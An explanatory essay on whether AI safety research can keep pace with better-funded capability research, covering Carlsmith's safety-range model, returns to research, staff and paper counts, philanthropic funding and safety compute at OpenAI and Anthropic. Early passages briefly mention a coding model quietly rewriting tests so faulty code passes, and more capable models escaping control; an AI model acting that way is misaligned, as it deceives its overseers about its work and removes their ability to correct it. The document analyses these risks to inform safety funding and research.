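# Whether AI safety research can keep pace when capability research has far more resources

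## What it would mean for safety research to keep pace

Companies that build advanced AI systems do two kinds of research on them. Capability research aims to make the systems able to do more, for example by training a larger model so that it can write longer programs. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm, for example by teaching a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon even when the user disguises the request. Capability research has far more people, money and computing power ("compute"). Both kinds of research share the same stock of chips with paying customers, so compute that goes to one use is unavailable for the others.

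Three kinds of safety research matter most to whether the field can keep pace. Oversight means having people or trusted AI systems check and correct what an AI system does. For example, a second model can read each command that a coding assistant is about to run and block any that would delete a customer's files. Detection means finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities or unwanted aims, by testing it or examining its internal workings. Before a release, for instance, testers may give a model hacking exercises to see whether it can break into a server. Alignment means training a model to pursue what its developers intend. An aligned coding model that cannot fix a bug reports the failure instead of quietly rewriting the test so that the faulty program passes.

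### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), offers a deliberately simple picture of what safety research has to keep pace with. It places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely with its current methods. Development is safe only while the frontier stays within the safety range.

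Three things affect whether that condition holds: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which includes most of what detection does and shows the developer where the range and the frontier lie; and capability restraint, the developer's ability to stop before the frontier leaves the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with poisonous slime on some surfaces. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime, a weak flashlight for spotting it, and the option of standing still until the path is clear. A better flashlight is not much use if they cannot stop walking. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point against people who want to win a race to human-level AI and trust safety research to make the race safe. Much of that research is risk evaluation, which loses most of its value if the developer will go ahead whatever the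 tests show.

On this view, safety research keeps pace when a developer's safety range covers its frontier, however much effort goes into the research. If the range starts well above the frontier, safety progress can be slow for a while. Once the frontier has left the range, safety research must advance faster than capability research, or the developer must stop advancing the frontier.

Carlsmith grants that the picture leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and several developers with different ranges and frontiers are working at once, so one careful company does not make the whole field safe. Carlsmith also declines to say where the line is today. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default would draw it very high or not at all.

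### Why a ratio of inputs is not a ratio of outputs

Suppose that capability research has sixteen times the resources of safety research. It does not follow that it makes sixteen times the progress. Researchers who work on the same problem duplicate one another's work, and the best projects get done first. Economists write this down as an idea production function. The version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is

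$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level $A$, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ reflects crowding, so each extra researcher adds less the further $\lambda$ lies below one. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

With $\lambda = 1/2$, research has square-root returns, so four times the input gives twice the output. If this holds in both fields, an input ratio of 16 to 1 becomes an output ratio of 4 to 1. The output ratio would be 2 to 1 with $\lambda = 1/4$ and 16 to 1 with $\lambda = 1$. Such crowding seems to be common. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs. But such studies usually measure output by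 patents or economic productivity, and safety research has no equivalent measure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes square-root returns for capability research but notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The two fields may also have different exponents, in which case the ratio of their results changes as both budgets grow, even if the ratio of the budgets stays constant. If both budgets grow sixteenfold, with $\lambda = 1/4$ for safety research and $\lambda = 1/2$ for capability research, safety output doubles while capability output quadruples.

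An output ratio of 4 to 1, even if correct, would not show whether safety research is keeping pace, because the two kinds of research produce different things. Suppose four units of capability work move the frontier up one step in a year, and safety research produces one unit in the same year. If making a new step safe takes one unit of safety work, the range of capability that safety methods cover rises as fast as the frontier, despite the 16 to 1 imbalance in resources. If it takes half a unit, safety gains ground. If it takes two, the range rises by half a step a year and the frontier eventually passes it.

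The need may also grow on the way up. Let the first step take half a unit of safety work and each later step a tenth of a unit more than the one before. For five years safety research runs a surplus. The sixth step uses up a full year's work, and from then on each step needs more than a year's output. The accumulated surplus covers the difference until the eleventh step, which exhausts it, and the twelfth step is unsafe. Nothing about the ratio of resources changed in those twelve years. (The numbers are invented, but any need that keeps growing against a constant safety output ends the same way.)

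In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works through a numerical example using risk judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. Gan measures the output of safety research by how many times it halves the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Without any protection, the final model would carry a risk about 57 times a proposed cap of roughly 1 percent a month, so safety research has to supply about 5.8 halvings. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17, or about 34 at half that productivity. A formula Gan fits to the same judgments implies that a company devoting 5 percent of its compute to safety needs about eight months per halving. Raising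 that share to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes safety research only about 2.7 times as fast. These figures follow from one group's judgments and are not estimates of real productivity, but Gan is right to work out first how much protection the next systems will need and then how fast the available resources can produce it.

Five quantities decide whether a small safety effort can keep up:

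- the returns to research on each side;
- how fast the need for safety work grows with capability;
- spillovers between the two kinds of research;
- calendar time that money cannot buy;
- the research labour that AI systems themselves supply to each side.

Most writers expect the later steps in capability to need more safety research than the earlier ones. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, reasoning that a more capable model is likelier to pursue goals nobody intended and better able to escape control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an expectation that most current alignment techniques will work only over a limited range of capability. If that is right, the need for safety research will jump when a technique stops working, and *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* raises the possibility that this will happen just as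 capability research is speeding up.

### Spillovers between the two kinds of research

Much AI research serves both safety and capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe two ways to improve a model's score on a safety measure. A researcher can improve that score alone, or make the whole model more capable, which raises the safety score along with other scores. They call this side effect on general capability a capabilities externality. Since a more capable model can do more harm as well as avoid more mistakes, they argue that a better safety score is not enough to show that the model is safer overall. They recommend looking at how much safety improved relative to general capability.

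Training on human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from capability research. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Some researchers regard learning what users want as a safety goal. But users prefer smarter models, and developers have used the technique to improve summaries, question answering and computer code. In Carlsmith's terms, it can expand both the safety range and the capability frontier, and it is unclear whether the gap between them widens or narrows. Work on truthfulness can also mix the two. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a capability gain, or by being honest and no more confident than its accuracy justifies. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

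Anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those in a model's training data, is a more encouraging case. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect such inputs. More accurate classifiers were better at detection by default, but detection could be improved without much change in accuracy.

Capability research can also benefit safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data, was a capability advance that also made models more robust and easier to monitor, but safety budgets don't include it. A ratio of safety to capability resources can therefore make safety's position look worse than it is, when capability work improves safety, or better than it is, when money labelled "safety" advances capabilities.

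Some researchers argue that safety work needs capability advances, because only strong models show the problems that matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that researchers could work on plenty of useful problems without such advances, and that the rest of the field would push capability forward anyway. Their prediction about the rest of the field has held up very well. But safety researchers do need strong models to study, because it is often hard to know whether a result from a weak system carries over to a powerful one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede.

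Gan roughly estimates how much spillovers matter when setting a safety budget. The estimate concerns a regulator who must divide a company's compute between safety and capability before learning how safety research works. If safety work doesn't affect capability, this ignorance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with the best choice an informed regulator could make from the same options. If safety work may also advance capability, ignorance can add 5.9 points in the main case, because an informed regulator would have known that the company could devote more compute to safety.

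### Calendar time and AI labour

Some safety work takes months or years whatever its budget. Developers learn about a model's faults partly by watching it in use, and Gan assumes that half of safety learning, at a safety share similar to today's, needs only time and no dedicated compute. If capability research goes twice as fast, each generation of models spends half as long at the frontier, and researchers have half as long to study and use it before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this their general argument against racing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, came to a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough and that developers should slow down to give prevention time to catch up.

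*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs ten to thirty years of research in which each result depends on the one before. If it does, safety research could not keep pace with capability research at its present speed, whatever share of resources it received.

AI labour could loosen that constraint or tighten it. Capability researchers already use AI systems to speed up their work. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, warns that if capability research can draw on vast amounts of AI labour while alignment research is limited by human labour, the frontier will probably leave the safety range quickly, at least if the problem is hard and nobody holds development back. If AI systems do safety research as well as they do capability research, both will speed up and the balance between them may hold. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*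 disputes the assumption behind this hope, that alignment research becomes more productive as models become more capable.

### Two readings of the imbalance

Some people find the current ratio alarming. AI companies say they will use human-level AI to solve alignment, but *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that they already employ many humans and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. It argues that companies will most likely divide their AI workers the same way, always using a rival a few months behind as the excuse, and that capability will then outrun safety. On this argument, the ratio matters as evidence of what companies choose when prioritizing safety would mean giving something up. People who share this worry often want a much larger share of resources to go to safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least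 a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The opposing view is that safety is a smaller task and doesn't need equal resources. A reader's reply below the same essay suggests it might be enough for a company to keep 5 percent of its resources on alignment throughout, because the alignment workforce would grow more powerful as alignment got harder. Safety researchers can also build on models and tools that capability research has already produced. Carlsmith allows in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that the problem may be really easy and need only a little human labour, but adds, "I don't want to bank on that."

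The reply is right that 5 percent is not necessarily too little. But the argument is reassuring only if the safety workforce becomes more capable at least as fast as the work becomes harder, and nobody has shown that it will. The reader acknowledges this, and guesses that the odds of success keep rising with the resources spent.

Someone who rejects parity can still think the current split is poor. If output grows with the square root of resources, and capability research has 16 units for every one in safety, moving one unit to safety raises safety output by 41 percent and lowers capability output by 3 percent. Under Gan's formula, in which half of safety learning does not respond to compute, the same doubling of safety's share still raises safety learning by about a fifth.

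## Counts of people, papers and money

### People

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so a total has to be added up organization by organization. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts 70 technical organizations, from company teams to single university groups, and 49 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents. The guesses add up to about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. For 2022, McAleese had estimated about 400, of whom 300 were technical.

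That is growth of about 40 percent a year. Technical work, which includes nearly all research on oversight, detection and alignment, grew by about 26 percent a year, and non-technical work by about 71 percent. So a lot of the growth comes from people who write policy or campaign for it. They may help with capability restraint, but they don't extend the safety range.

Even the 26 percent figure is uncertain, because it compares two different lists. McAleese's 2025 list includes some organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. All the organizations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 now have about 385 technical people in total. If they had already been that large in 2022, the field would have grown by only 16 percent a year. That is surely too low, since many of them have grown. A curve that McAleese fitted to the whole period since 2010 gives 21 percent, which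 seems a fair middle figure.

One reader of the census cited data suggesting that the number of capability researchers grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. If capability staff grow by 35 percent a year and technical safety staff by 21 percent, the ratio of capability to safety staff doubles in a little over six years.

Other readers thought the census count was too low. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One reader put DeepMind's team above 40, and McAleese agreed that the companies might have many more people who work on safety some of the time. Academics are also hard to count. Many do safety research without belonging to a self-described safety organization, and the list leaves out a number of Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a well-known university group, counted about 18 technical researchers there, while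 McAleese had 10. The census also overcounts in places. It lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, and the 2025 version has more than 100. If each new count finds people who had already been working for years, the latest one probably misses people too. The reader estimated that the true technical figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200. The increase is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 2025 model assumes that every organization has had its present size since it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. That assumption alone would raise the early figures,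 even if no more researchers had been found.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's count for the companies is much larger. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared their investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The digest puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

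One count puts the number of safety researchers at OpenAI at 15 and another puts it at 200, probably because they use different definitions of safety. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs, and Olson's total may mix them. Replacing McAleese's figure of 85 for the three largest companies with Olson's 373 would raise the technical census from about 600 to about 890.

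The 3.4 percent figure is also easy to misread, because most of the 11,000 employees are not capability researchers. The companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that openings in "go-to-market" roles were increasing fast. Olson's figures give about 29 employees per safety worker. If a third of the other employees did capability research, there would be fewer than 10 capability researchers per safety worker.

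McAleese doesn't think a field of this size is hopelessly small. He compares it to the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000 (both figures came from ChatGPT with web search). On this view, a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. That's fair as far as it goes, but the human genome stayed the same length while people sequenced it, whereas the AI safety problem can grow as capabilities advance.

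### Papers

Conference papers can be counted without relying on staff pages. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used every paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

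| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold, but the rise since 2023 is more reliable than the series as a whole. When a class is rare, a small error rate greatly distorts its count. If the model wrongly put 1 percent of the other papers in the safety class, about 535 of the 2,328 papers in that class would be false, nearly a quarter. In 2019, an error rate of a third of a percent would account for all nine safety papers. The people who built the dataset describe the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes as fuzzy. They estimate that they missed about 10 percent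 of the papers' links to safety organizations, but this doesn't measure how often the model misclassified papers.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has the most papers, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Oversight has 226, spread across scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge), monitoring, and control (using a model safely even if it has unwanted aims). Only nine of these are on control, but much safety work appears in blog posts, reports and workshops, so this count is a poor guide to how much control research exists.

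The dataset also bears on the objection about academics. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 (about 16 percent) did. Most of the growth comes from researchers whom a census of safety organizations is likely to miss. This is encouraging about the size of the effort, but perhaps not about its focus, because the papers classed as safety include some on narrow topics with only a vague connection to serious risks.

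We can learn much less about the companies from their publications. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models. The more serious problem is that companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, while many of them freely publish safety work. A company could therefore multiply its capability research without any change in its published safety share.

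### Money

More than half of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Other funders bring the total to about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The largest other funders in 2026 are Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Longview may direct $350 million, up from about $60 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation made no such grants in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026.

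These totals are rough. Some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice, and a grant committed in 2026 may pay for work until 2029.

Government figures are a worse measure of annual research spending. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, lists $100 million for the UK's safety institute, $50 million for Canada's and $10 million for the American one, plus at least €100 million for implementing the European Union's AI Act. The page gives starting years but no end dates, so these sums may not be annual budgets, and the EU money is for work that is mostly not research.

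The companies don't disclose their own safety spending, but it may be as large as the philanthropic total. If each of Olson's 373 people costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, that comes to about $0.4 billion, excluding computing power. Adding $0.5 billion from philanthropy and perhaps $0.16 billion from the three national institutes brings safety spending in 2025 to roughly $1 billion. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a similar range of $0.7 billion to $1.25 billion.

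Figures for capability spending differ by a factor of nearly five. EA Crux Project's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* estimates that companies, investors and governments put about $470 billion into AI in 2025, more than half of it capital spending by large technology companies. Much of that isn't research, because data centres also serve paying customers. *Safety Spending at Scale* uses a narrower figure of $100 billion or more for capabilities. EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* uses total industry spending of at least $300 billion and compares it with philanthropic safety funding alone.

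The ratio depends on which figures go above and below the line:

| Above the line | Below the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All AI capital in 2025, $470 billion | Philanthropic safety money, $0.5 billion | 940 to 1 |
| Industry AI spending in 2025, $300 billion | Philanthropic safety money, $0.5 billion | 600 to 1 |
| Capability spending, $100 billion | All safety spending, $0.7–1.25 billion | 80 to 1 up to 143 to 1 |
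| All staff at four companies, 11,000 | Their safety staff, 373 | 29 to 1 |
| Other conference papers in 2026, 10,980 | Safety papers, 999 | 11 to 1 |

People also quote a ratio of 10,000 to 1, which appears in *Safety Research & Resources* but is very hard to reproduce. Even if all $470 billion of AI capital counted as capability spending, safety spending at that ratio would be $47 million, less than a seventh of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. The same wiki page gives an estimate of $250 million to $400 million for global safety research, which would require capability spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. The ratio might hold for one narrow kind of safety research, but it can't describe the whole field in 2025.

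The ratio of roughly 100 to 1 is the closest to a fair comparison for judging pace, because it includes the companies' safety teams and leaves out much of the spending on customers. If output on both sides grows with the square root of resources, capability research would produce about ten times as much as safety research. The ratio of people is much lower than the ratio of money, probably because capability research uses far more chips per researcher. The split of computing power inside companies may matter more than either ratio.

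The ratios are also changing quickly. *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* projects AI investment of $340 billion to $630 billion a year for 2026 to 2028. With philanthropic money at $1.8 billion, the ratio would be between 190 and 350 to 1, down from 940 to 1 in 2025. AI investment may well exceed the projection, but it would have to reach about $1.7 trillion in 2026 to offset the increase in grants. Ratios from 2024 or 2025 therefore probably make philanthropy look smaller than it now is.

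### What more outside money buys

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems robust and honest, is an example of how an established group can use a large grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows annually and run three large workshops a year instead of two. Most of the money seems to have come from Coefficient Giving, which granted $28.7 million over three years (Longterm Wiki, 2026). That is about $9.6 million a year, or $320,000 for each of 30 researchers, including the fellows and workshops. At that price, another $100 million a year would pay for about 300 researchers, 1.5 times the number in the technical census.

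It would do so only if 300 suitable people were available, and the larger grants of 2026 don't seem to be only for hiring. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a group known for its work on AI control. McAleese counted ten people there in 2025. Even if Redwood grew fivefold, to 50 people, the grant would come to $700,000 per person per year. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to budget more for computing power and to plan higher salaries to compete for top talent.

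A safety group can use a grant to buy computing power and run larger experiments almost as soon as the money arrives. A higher salary adds to safety research if it attracts someone who would otherwise have worked on capabilities or outside AI, but if it attracts someone from another safety team, the field pays more for the same researcher.

Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The second grant took 12 days from the first conversation and could bring in people from outside the field. Coefficient Giving also hopes that staff at the leading AI companies will leave to start safety projects. A founder from a capability team would add to safety research and take away from capability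 research, while a founder from a company's safety team would leave a gap on that team.

AI safety research has no shortage of beginners. Research fellowships, which give newcomers a few months of training with a mentor, should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times the number of people in the 2025 technical census. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, though the share may be lower for less selective programmes.

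The field lacks people to supervise fellows. Experienced researchers are scarce, so organizations look for recruits who can contribute without much help, and most fellows are too junior for that. Research managers are especially hard to find, as are heads of operations, who set up hiring, contracts and finances when an organization grows from ten staff to fifty. Generalist jobs can draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. AI systems that take over routine research tasks may shift demand even further towards senior staff.

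Grantmakers are even scarcer, with only about 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide in the spring of 2026. If they distribute $1.8 billion this year, each will handle an average of $30 million to $60 million. Coefficient Giving says that its staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

There is still a case that money is short. Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones. It also avoids whole categories of project because of its own position, and since it supplies more than half of the money, a group it cannot fund has few other sources. Some people in the field argue that research charities now have plenty of money while lobbying and advocacy groups have far too little. Much of the evidence for a shortage of people comes from Coefficient Giving, which awards grants, and MATS, which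 trains researchers, and such organizations will naturally notice the shortages closest to their own work. If higher salary offers do bring in senior people from outside the field, then the apparent shortage of people is partly a shortage of money.

For technical research outside the companies, though, the shortage of experienced people looks like the tighter limit in 2026. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled in a year, and nothing in the census suggests that the number of researchers can grow as fast. If budgets triple while technical staff grow by 26 percent, and output rises with the square root of staff, output grows by only about 12 percent, plus whatever the extra computing power adds. Money can help to train managers, but that takes years. Coefficient Giving concludes that a dollar now is worth more to organizations than a dollar in two years, because they need time to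 hire and plan.

Much more money may come from gifts promised by Anthropic, its founders and its staff, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion by one estimate, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. The seven founders have promised 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and all of these values move with the share price.

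Very little of this can reach a research group soon. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs, and the Public Benefit Fund has not announced a timetable. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement.

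The money is also not reserved for AI safety. AsiaOne describes nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare that hope to receive some of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of the staff's money will go to groups aligned with effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among several priorities. But if the Public Benefit Fund paid out 5 percent a year and only a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Some critics expect such donors to favour technical research that suits Anthropic over campaigns to restrain AI companies, which would send the new money to the part of the field that is already best funded.

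Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much funding the field could absorb. In the base case, the money available each year rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn more of their shares into grants. The field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028 and doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has been delayed or gone elsewhere.

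Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the near-term numbers already look too low. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field can use in 2028 in the model. This is partly because Chuzeville counts only "strict" AI safety and starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, well below Coefficient Giving's own total for that year, and partly because committing money is easier than using it well. The order of events is more believable than the dates, since share sales can multiply the money within a year while the number of people able to direct research grows much more slowly.

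## Computing power for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

A safety team inside an AI company has to ask the company's leadership for compute. OpenAI promised one such team a share of its compute in 2023, and Anthropic published its own figure for safety work in 2026.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which had four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date. A critical column from that month, Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, described the promise more broadly as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute.

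Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the team was formed, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024). Days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total never came close to 20 percent. According to OODA Loop, the refusals blocked the team's work and helped push several members to resign. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that more safety researchers left that summer.

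According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Each older chip does less work, so the team's share of usable computing power may have been even smaller.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed people on or near the team, who had reason to be angry, but the accounts agree with one another. OpenAI has offered little in reply. It did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the missing compute. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Superalignment was never OpenAI's only safety team, so 1 to 2 percent is not the share of compute that the whole company devoted to safety.

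### Why the wording mattered

One person familiar with the pledge told reporters that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. The amount pledged also depended heavily on which total the percentage applied to. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount is 6.7 percent of the company's total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three.

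OpenAI's compute actually grew faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, starts from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt. In units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 100,000 to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. The pledge could therefore have meant any of these amounts, in H100 equivalents:

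| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 340,000 | 20% |
| 5% of each year's total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 85,000 | 5% |
| 20% of the 2023 total | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |

By the end of 2025 the most generous reading is worth 68 times the least generous. (The base is approximate. OpenAI had fewer chips running in July 2023 than in December, but "secured" may have included chips on order.)

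The ambiguity does not excuse what the team reported, because little of this growth had happened by the time the team closed. If OpenAI's compute had doubled between the end of 2023 and May 2024, a fifth of the 2023 amount would still have been 10 percent of the total, and a twentieth would have been 2.5 percent. The reported 1 to 2 percent is below both.

If the team had survived, though, OpenAI could have given it a full fifth of the 2023 compute, and by the end of 2025 that would have been only 1.2 percent of the company's total, about the share that people complained about in 2024. It would still have been a lot of computing. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, and the company had an average of around a million H100 equivalents that year, so the team's 20,000 would have cost about $0.3 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year.

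### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

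Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outsider can check how many chips a company runs much more easily than how seriously its researchers take a risk. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures. It also expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, so the 6 percent reflects a company still competing with its rivals.

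That percentage is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that answer customers' requests. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers. If research took two thirds of all compute, 6 percent of research compute would be 4 percent of the total, and if research took half, it would be 3 percent.

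Some safety work may also fall outside the research total. Companies run classifiers, small models that screen customers' requests for misuse, alongside their products. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made up a breakdown to show what a full disclosure could look like:

| Use of compute (invented example) | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
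| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the research with little effect on capabilities is safety research, this company could honestly report that safety uses 4 percent of its total compute or 6 percent of its research compute. It could also include the classifiers and report 8 percent of total compute.

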